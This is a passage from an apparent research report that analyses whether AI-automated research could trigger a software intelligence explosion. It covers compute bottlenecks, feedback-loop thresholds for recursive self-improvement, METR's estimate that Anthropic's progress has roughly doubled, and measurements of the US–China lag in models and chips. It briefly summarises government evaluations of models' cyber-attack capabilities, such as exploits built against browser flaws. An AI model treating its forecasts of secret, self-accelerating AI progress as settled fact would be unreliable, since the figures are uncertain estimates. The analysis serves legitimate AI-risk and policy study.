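Eth and Davidson give several reasons why a fixed stock of chips might not stop automated researchers. One is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If someone could train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that size. In the simplest version of this argument, doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run. The two inputs then grow together, so compute never becomes scarcer relative to labour, whatever the elasticity.

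The argument fails if useful experiments must stay close in size to the best models. Each experiment then uses the same share of a laboratory's chips however good its software becomes, so a laboratory with fixed chips can't run more of them. Whitfill and Wu assume this size requirement in their second model, and much of the disagreement about compute bottlenecks is over whether it exists.

The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can show what will work at large scale. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. But Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have achieved little, so researchers could not have learned the method's value from small experiments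 alone. Predicting how a known method will scale seems easier than finding out which new method will work.

Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to get more from each large experiment. They could find bugs before starting, stop a run once the result was clear, and compare every result with all earlier ones. They could also shift effort to areas that need little compute, such as prompting and the tools around a model. These changes would raise the elasticity above what human laboratories have shown. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much waste better researchers could remove. A laboratory that already chooses its largest experiments carefully would gain less.

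### The case for direct experiments

More years of the same data would not settle the matter, because staff, chips and model sizes would probably keep rising together. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), therefore called for direct tests. A laboratory could randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra compute to others, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version in which AI systems provide the extra labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

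As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still list such experiments among the evidence they want from AI companies. They report a related result from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. People's progress on the same task held up much better as spending rose, with each further 1 percent of speed costing an estimated $2,500.

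This result suggests that a million AI researchers would not be a million times as useful as one. It is weaker evidence about compute bottlenecks, because the agents' costs include both their own thinking and the chips for their experiments. The curve also comes from a single run on a small problem, and the agents may have lacked good ideas rather than chips. More capable agents might keep finding improvements for longer.

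### What a bottleneck does to a lead

A tight compute bottleneck reduces the value of automating first. With an elasticity of 0.5 and λ of 0.6, even unlimited labour would shorten software's doubling time only from six months to about four. A six-month head start would then be worth 1.5 doublings instead of one, much less than the gaps in the simulations that assume an elasticity of 1.

The difference in compute then has more time to affect the outcome. With the threefold compute advantage from the two-laboratory simulation, the leader is 1.9 times as fast as the follower. If the leader completes one doubling every four months, it needs two years for six doublings, while the follower needs almost four years. The follower's lag grows from 6 months to about 28, with the difference in compute adding about 22 months.

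If compute is a tight bottleneck, a follower can make up for a late start by getting more chips, and a leader that loses its chip advantage can't rely on having automated first.

If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, having fewer chips need not slow a follower's research. With a third of the leader's chips, it can train models a third as large and run as many experiments at that scale as the leader runs at its own. But it would be learning how to improve smaller models. Whether this is a serious handicap depends on whether methods found at one size work equally well at another.

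### Algorithms that need scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with two language model designs, the LSTM, which was standard before 2017, and the transformer, which has since replaced it. They trained versions of each at many sizes and compared how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

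They also removed newer components from a modern transformer. Most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the benefit was about the same at every size they tested. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes since the LSTM together improved efficiency 7.9-fold, rather than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying their separate gains.

Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain comes from the move to the transformer and from the Chinchilla rule, which corrected how developers divided compute between larger models and more training data. At a budget about a million times smaller, the total gain may have been only 20-fold.

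Earlier work found a smaller role for the transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and others, compared 103 transformers with 127 other models and credited the transformer with about a sevenfold gain, or 20 percent of all algorithmic progress over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues put its share at 72 percent. Much of the difference arises because they let the gain grow with compute.

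Their larger figure depends on a long extrapolation. Their biggest experimental models had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), and the compute budgets of 2023 were several orders of magnitude larger than any they tested. LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning. The experiments leave out better data and the training that teaches models to reason, which have driven much of the progress since 2023. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data seems to explain more easily than scale does. There is good evidence that some important algorithms need scale, but weaker evidence on how much of current progress also depends on it.

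If much of software progress depends on growth in compute, historical estimates of r are too high for a laboratory with little compute. The 3,360-fold gain at the larger compute budget is 11.7 doublings and the 20-fold gain at the smaller one is 4.3, so a laboratory that had stayed at the smaller budget would have measured an r about 63 percent lower for the same research effort. This comparison exaggerates the effect of holding chips fixed for a year, because compute would not have grown a millionfold in that time. Ho nevertheless concludes that a software explosion is less likely than he used to think, though he gives about a 15 percent chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

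### A follower that can't use what it copies

Algorithms whose gains depend on scale make a compute advantage more valuable. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, going from the lower level of performance to the higher one takes about 27 times as much compute with a transformer and about 100 times as much with an LSTM, the older design. When two laboratories switch from LSTMs to transformers, both improve, but the one with more compute improves more. A 27-fold compute advantage then brings as large a performance lead as a 100-fold advantage would have brought with LSTMs.

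This weakens one of the follower's usual ways of catching up, since in the leakage model a copied method closes part of the gap. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which training compute limits how much an algorithm can help. In their formula, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If the leader has ten units of compute and the follower has one, the leader is ten times as capable when both use poor algorithms, of quality 1, and 100 times as capable when both use excellent ones, of quality 100. Real algorithms are less extreme, but the example shows that a shared algorithm can help the leader more than the follower.

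The follower may also be slower to find such algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method can look unremarkable in small tests but prove valuable in large ones, so a lab with few chips might reject it. If the leader publishes its results, the follower at least learns which methods to try, but in a secret intelligence explosion it would have to use its scarce large experiments to find out.

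This disadvantage may not last if the leader's chip supply stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because growing compute made such methods more useful. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for methods that get more from the same compute, as university laboratories already do. Some of those methods might also work with less compute, and a follower that obtained them would have less need to match the leader's chip supply.

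## Measurements of AI-driven speed-up inside AI companies

Historical data can't show what automated researchers would achieve with a fixed number of chips, but AI companies now use AI heavily in their own research, and some have begun to measure its effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed evidence, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before late 2025 and attributes most of the increase to AI. At that pace, a lead of a few months already means a larger gap in capability than it used to. It is much harder to establish whether progress would keep accelerating without more chips and staff.

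### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues describe AI research as a set of quantities, such as software efficiency and AI capability, linked in feedback loops. The strength of each link is the percentage by which one quantity rises when the quantity before it rises by 1 percent. They multiply the strengths of the links in a loop, then add up the loops. With staff and chips held constant, progress accelerates by itself if

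direct effect + (software → capability) × (capability → rate of improvement) > 1

The direct effect is how much past improvements help or hinder the search for new ones. For example, suppose it is 0.3 and the two links have strengths of 0.5 and 0.8. The loop through AI contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which brings the total to 0.7. When software efficiency doubles, the rate of improvement rises by only 62 percent, so the next doubling takes longer than the last. If the second link were twice as strong, the total would be 1.1 and each doubling would take less time than the last.

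Cunningham and colleagues leave the slower feedback loops through revenue out of their calibration, though they consider it obvious that these loops already operate inside AI firms. A leader with fast-growing sales could therefore accelerate even if the research loop were too weak to cause acceleration alone.

### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues model the research loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They set the returns to research at 1, and their estimate from past models implies that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort. This means each point must raise research effort by 15 percent in the model's logarithmic units, or about 17 percent compounded.

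The estimate of 9 percent a point comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 alongside another model, Claude Mythos Preview, its staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, compounded. The gain would have had to be almost twelvefold to reach the threshold.

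Both the 9 percent estimate and the threshold are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high, and productivity at human tasks isn't the same as total research effort, which also depends on chips. If labour has a third of the weight in research, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point. But if Ho's higher figure for software progress is right, returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. The calibration helps show which quantities to measure, but it can't rule out that the loop already sustains itself.

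Some of the evidence suggests that each point has become more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions by Anthropic's staff and its models, in which Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time, against 50 percent for models released in 2025. They also quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1 percent or less. That share measures how much OpenAI uses AI, and if progress hasn't risen to match, its growth suggests lower returns on research effort.

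### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Anthropic's various measures give very different impressions of how much AI has changed its research.

| Measure at Anthropic | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by mid-2026 |
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity with AI | About 4-fold in April 2026, about 12-fold in October |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
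| Rate of improvement on capability tests | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 |

*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of it from a general instruction, though people still supervise. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Even if the 26 percent is exactly right, it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If these tasks used to take 26 percent of the total time, Claude now does them instantly, and people do everything else one step at a time at their old speed, the whole process is 1.35 times as fast. If Claude instead takes as long as a person did, the process is no faster, though the person is free to do other work.

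The share can also understate AI's contribution, because AI can speed up the other 74 percent without leading any of it. Counts of code can overstate that contribution, since eight times as much code can include a lot that nobody would have found worth writing before.

Staff estimates come closer to measuring speed, but people judge their own productivity poorly. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, thought a survey of how staff used AI provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. By contrast, METR's (2026) repeat trial with software developers probably underestimated the benefit of AI, because some developers held back the tasks where they expected it to help most.

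A large gain in individual productivity can produce a much smaller gain in the pace of research. Davidson and Houlden's median assumption is that doubling research labour makes software progress 23 percent faster. Under that assumption, a 12-fold increase in labour makes software progress only 2.1 times as fast.

### The evidence for a doubled pace

METR's researchers spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR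 estimates that progress is about twice as fast, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

The result depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thezvi writes that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

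METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. The cause is less clear for late 2025, when METR thinks other factors played a large part. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. New training methods, like the one behind these models, can speed up progress even if people do all the research.

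Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

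The factor of two is not settled. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate how much AI's general usefulness has improved. Diario Popular's account of the study, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, notes that progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its judgement. Still, METR had much better access than any earlier outside study, and its estimate is the best available for any leading laboratory.

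Software progress must have sped up by more than AI progress as a whole. If half of earlier progress came from software, as Forethought assumes, and the contribution of compute stayed the same, doubling the total pace required software to improve three times as fast. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up corresponds to software progress 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes an eightfold speed-up on full automation, so a substantial part of that speed-up may come before full automation.

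If the pace of progress doubles, a rival six months behind faces a tenfold gap in effective compute instead of a 3.2-fold one. This assumes that the faster pace has lasted for the whole six months and that a point on the index still corresponds to the same amount of effective compute. Speed-ups ranging from 1.3 to 3 times give gaps of 4.5-fold to 32-fold.

### Fast progress without a self-sustaining loop

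None of this shows that the research loop sustains itself. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, just no faster than before, whereas the condition is about what would happen if it stopped. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes the distinction precise with a number that plays the same role as k in a nuclear reactor:

R = (gain × share transmitted) / hardening

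The gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity. The share transmitted is the part of that gain that reaches the next model after checking, testing and training. Hardening is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose a small improvement could raise research productivity by 10 percent, but a fifth of that gain is lost because people can't check the AI's work fast enough, and further progress becomes 6 percent harder. The remaining gain is 8 percent, so R is 8/6, or about 1.3, and small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next.

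In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, more chips or staff can speed up progress without changing R. A laboratory can therefore progress very quickly with R below 1, or have R above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. To tell whether R is above 1, researchers would have to measure the gain and the hardening over several generations of models, so a single year of faster-rising test scores isn't enough.

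Burtsev also shows that the time needed to turn an improvement into a new model limits how fast gains can compound. If R is 1.2 and each cycle takes three months, the extra progress from a small improvement can't double in less than about eleven months, however much research the laboratory does. If R is 2, it can double in three months. A loop only slightly above the threshold therefore adds little during a six-month lead, unless the cycle gets much shorter.

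The acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others. If two steps each use half of a laboratory's compute and AI improves one until it needs almost no compute, total efficiency nearly doubles, then stops improving until the other step becomes more efficient too. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already gets half of a chip's maximum performance can improve only twofold.

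METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more data, and it isn't confident in its current view. Human judgement may be a bottleneck. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far.

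R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a small experiment that supports the same conclusion. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to investigate the main questions of two unpublished research papers. They read the literature, set up the machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they struggled to choose hypotheses and kept following unpromising ones. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. Two papers are too few to measure research ability, and Anthropic's newer internal models may do better. But the result suggests that Mythos Preview's success in choosing between research decisions may not carry over to running a whole project.

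### The follower's own automation

Much less is known about research automation in China. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, predicted in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year and said that her field already had a workable path towards it. Her comments show interest in automating research, but not how much faster Chinese laboratories are working. Reporting is also incomplete outside China. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting by leading laboratories on how much of their research AI does or how many improvements come from its ideas.

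A follower can speed up its research without the leader's newest model. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports two surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their productivity gain from AI. They estimated a fourfold gain in April 2026 and a 12-fold gain in October, when they were using the most capable internal model. Suppose a follower has AI equal to the April model and uses it as well as Anthropic did. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumption, AI would make the follower's software progress 1.5 times as fast and the leader's 2.1 times as fast. With the same chips and staff as the leader, the follower would advance at 72 percent of the leader's speed, compared with 47 percent without AI. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, but the follower would get much of the benefit even if both overstate productivity by the same proportion.

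A follower moving at 72 percent of the leader's speed keeps the same lag if it is six months behind on the same path, since by next April it would have AI equal to the leader's October model and get the same boost. The lag grows if the follower uses equally capable AI less effectively than the leader did. For example, if AI at a given level lets the leader move at twice the old pace but the follower at only 1.5 times the old pace, a step that takes the leader 12 months takes the follower 16, which adds four months to its lag.

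The leader's public models could also help a follower that can use them for research, by giving it better tools than its own models, though still not the best ones. The study at Anthropic found three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October, so a company relying on Anthropic's public models would have been using somewhat older AI.

Knowing how to use AI for research matters as well as having it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly on the grounds that details of what was driving the speed-up might give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also gave commercial reasons, so his statement is weak evidence of how useful the details would be. If he is right, part of the leader's advantage is methods that a rival could adopt quickly after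 learning about them.

In Burtsev's model, such exchanges could also help the leader. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own research, and improvements flowing from one to the other add 0.4 in each direction. Neither laboratory would sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined R is 1.1, which is enough to sustain one. If improvements flow only from the leader to the follower, the combined R stays at 0.7. A leader that has an R below 1 and uses its rival's work would therefore lose some of its own acceleration by cutting the rival off, whereas a leader with an R above 1 could accelerate in secret.

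A follower with few chips may find it harder to run AI researchers than to obtain capable models. AI researchers use compute that could otherwise go to experiments, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that heavy users are devoting a rapidly growing share of their compute to them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that Chinese companies, like OpenAI in 2024, use most of their research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. To run as many AI researchers as the leader, these companies would therefore have to give up some experiments or buy more chips.

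## Measurements of the US–China gap in models and compute

Every calculation so far has relied on assumptions about the follower's lag and its shortage of chips relative to the leader. Outside researchers have measured China's lag behind the United States and the compute gap between them, though not very precisely. The lag is usually estimated at about seven months, but estimates for particular skills range from zero to about eight months. Estimates of usable US compute range from 3.5 to 16 times China's.

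### How test scores turn into months

The most widely used measurement uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last day on which the best American score was no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time between those two days, and it has averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14 months. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook the original GPT-4.

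These data run to about December 2025. By then Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had scored 145.3, while OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April. Models within one point of each other count as equal, so o3 still counted as better, and the lag in mid-December was eight months. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point more, it would have counted as equal to o3, and the lag would have been measured from a later American model, such as xAI's Grok 4 from July. That could have shortened the lag by up to three months.

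The scores are less precise than this rule. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points, so tenfold growth a year adds about 15. Epoch's uncertainty interval for DeepSeek-V3.2, another leading Chinese model, is six points wide, or about five months of progress at that rate.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154.0, 8.7 points more than Qwen3-Max. By the same conversion, this capability gap equals just under two doublings of effective compute, so the American model had about 3.8 times as much as the Chinese one.

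For 2026, Epoch AI has compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed ones. This is a reasonable proxy for the US–China gap because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Since January, open-weight models have trailed by an average of only four months, a shorter lag than before, but the average capability gap has not shrunk much and is still eight points. Eight points in four months is 24 points a year, 1.6 times the usual pace of progress. That would fit the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, but the timing of a few releases could also explain it.

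### Looking back and looking forward

A lag measured this way covers only levels that the follower has already reached. For example, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated a score of 155.5 on Epoch's index for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. That score falls between those of two OpenAI models that had come out 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier.

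scaling01 projected when a Chinese model will match the best American one, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 with an estimated score of 161. Extending the trend of the best Chinese models gives March 2027, 11 months after Mythos. Extending the separate trends of Moonshot and its rival Z.ai gives late December 2026 for both, a little under nine months after Mythos.

If both countries improved along parallel straight lines, the backward-looking and forward-looking lags would be equal. Mythos was a jump, but adding it to the data left scaling01's backward-looking figure unchanged because Kimi K3 was far below Mythos's level. The backward-looking lag, which is the usual measure, would therefore be slow to show an intelligence explosion, since the leader can pull far ahead without changing it. The forward-looking figure would show the change sooner, but it is a forecast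 that assumes the Chinese trend continues, and its 90 percent range on the national trend is roughly 9 to 14 months.

### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argues that this understates the US lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs seem to rush theirs out. Its essay adds two months to Epoch's estimate, which brings the lag to about nine months.

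The two months are the writer's personal estimate, but Mythos suggests the estimate is plausible. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. Fable 5, which has almost the same score, came out in June. The lag behind that level of ability is three and a half months longer when measured from February instead of June.

The right date depends on the question. A laboratory can use a model in its own research as soon as the model works, so the earlier date suits a race to automate research. The release date is more relevant to a follower that learns from the leader's public models, because it can't start until they are released.

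### Tests that the developer chooses

DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two or eight months behind American models, depending on who chose the tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, it matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and two of them were not public. It combined the results using item response theory, a method from school testing that Epoch's index also uses. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the model's chance of success depends on the difference between them. When the two scores are equal, the model succeeds half the time.

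The eight-month gap comes mostly from the less familiar tests. In three mathematics competitions for school students, V4 Pro scored within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both were close to the maximum. On the private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On abstract puzzles that developers had little chance to train on, V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent.

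CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI, so there is reason for caution about its estimate of the gap. But CAISI checked that it was running DeepSeek's model properly by reproducing the company's own score on a science exam, and its estimate is close to Epoch's.

A similar difference appeared with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private programming test.

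### The lag by domain

The measured gap depends on the subject tested about as much as on the choice of tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at building the visible parts of websites. In Epoch's early results, which scaling01 cites, the same model trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model in very hard mathematics. The table lists the 2026 Chinese results in order of lag.

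| What the tests cover | Chinese model | American comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building websites | Kimi K3 (July) | Ahead of all of them | None |
| Everyday usefulness | Kimi K3 (July) | Models about six weeks old | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Cyber attacks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| Overall, Epoch's index | Kimi K3 (July) | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
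| Overall, CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Very hard mathematics | Kimi K3 (July) | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | Over 7 months |
| Overall, CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |

The second row comes from an index by the company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding problems. On that index, scaling01 projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027, whereas the two trends never cross on Epoch's index.

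Governments have paid the most attention to cyber attacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Even a short lag can mean a large difference in what models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most capable American models built an attack that took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. These tests covered only part of the field, and UK AISI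 and CAISI call the results preliminary.

Chinese models thus do best where tests are public and answers are easy to check, and worst on unfamiliar or very hard problems. Research involves both kinds of problem. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matches the best American model at making code run faster on AI chips, which directly helps a laboratory that has few chips.

### What the compute ratios count

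Many estimates of the US advantage in compute can be right at once because they compare different things. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours says the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese companies can also buy foreign-made chips or rent them abroad, so the ratio of computing power available to the two countries is much lower.

Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the ratio of US to Chinese compute at about 9 to 1. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found a ratio of about 16 to 1 between the two countries' top laboratories, even after counting the compute that the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai)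 combined.

| What the ratio compares | US to China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power that each country makes | 50 | 80,000 Hours |
| Compute available to the top laboratories | 16 | IFP, in ChinaTalk |
| Anthropic's spending against MiniMax and Zhipu together | Over 10 | Epoch AI |
| All AI compute available to each country | 9 | Parrack |
| All AI compute, on a lower estimate | 5 | AI Futures Project |
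| One leading laboratory against a Chinese counterpart | 3.5 | Parrack |

The compute ratio between laboratories can be higher or lower than the ratio between countries, because it depends on how each country's chips are divided and which laboratories are compared. The AI Futures Project earlier estimated that OpenAI had five to ten times as much compute as DeepSeek. A ratio of 3.5 presumably refers to a Chinese company with many more chips than DeepSeek. 80,000 Hours applies the figure of 16 to the two countries as a whole, but Parrack's 9 fits that comparison better.

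The gap in spending between US and Chinese companies can understate the gap in compute. The AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025, and estimates that sanctions make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. If prices would be equal without sanctions, American companies got about 6.4 times as much new compute.

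Counting chips by their raw speed also leaves out differences in data transfer and software. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Huawei's best chip did about a third as many operations per second as Nvidia's. It also moved data more slowly, and developers complained that its software was unstable and badly documented. A cluster of Huawei chips would therefore usually train a model more slowly than a cluster of Nvidia chips with the same nominal speed.

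The US–China ratio in research compute can also be very different from the ratio in total compute. If China puts half of its compute into research and the United States matches that amount, the research ratio is 1 to 1. By Parrack's calculation, the United States then has about 17 times as much compute as China left for other uses.

Comparing single training runs gives different ratios. Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, but only about four times as much as Qwen3-Max, though the two Chinese models have almost the same score. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that a country short of chips can still produce a strong model because export controls affect one training run less than a whole industry. The lag in models is therefore a poor guide to how many copies each side can run, which matters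 because automated research would need a great many.

### From a ratio to months

If two laboratories have equally good software, the ratio of their compute is also the ratio of their effective compute, and the leader's pace turns it into a lag:

lag in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth factor)

At tenfold growth a year, a 16-fold gap equals 14.4 months. IFP estimates about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. The difference may be only rounding. The tenfold figure rounds down 12.6, the product of yearly growth factors of 4.2 for compute and 3 for software, and using 12.6 gives 13.1 months.

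Another way to measure the gap is to estimate how long the follower must wait until its own chips are enough to train a model as good as the leader's present one. This depends on catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates this rate using models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the successive models that reached that level with less training compute than any before. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines, with weights that the author chose by judgement.

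| Yearly growth or fall in cost | Ratio of 16 | Ratio of 9 | Ratio of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 30 months | 24 months | 14 months |
| 10-fold | 14 months | 11 months | 6.5 months |
| 16-fold | 12 months | 9.5 months | 5.4 months |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 6.4 months | 3.7 months |

The bottom two rows hold the follower's chips fixed. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute needs only six to eight months if its compute also grows 4.2-fold a year. That is roughly the lag Epoch observes.

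The estimate is uncertain. Its author expected 20-fold progress the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The capability scores come from the Artificial Analysis index, on which Chinese models look closest to the leaders. A commenter on the post thought the result was too high, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to the tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three other estimates of algorithmic progress, all only about three- or fourfold a year. At threefold a year, with fixed chips, it would take two and a half years to make up a ratio of 16.

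The estimates differ partly because the high one covers training after the main run, which has produced much of the recent progress, while the older threefold estimate covers only the main run.

### Half the lag that compute predicts

According to IFP's figures, the top Chinese laboratories should be about 13 months behind the US based on compute alone, but their models are six or seven months behind. The laboratories have a sixteenth of the chips, yet their models are behind by a factor of only about four in effective compute. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it thinks shortens the lag by about 6.5 months.

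Part of the difference may come from the measurements. If the true lag is nine months, counting the models that American laboratories hold back, and the right ratio is 9, the predicted lag is 11 months, which leaves little to explain. If the right ratio is 3.5, the predicted lag is 6.5 months and the puzzle disappears.

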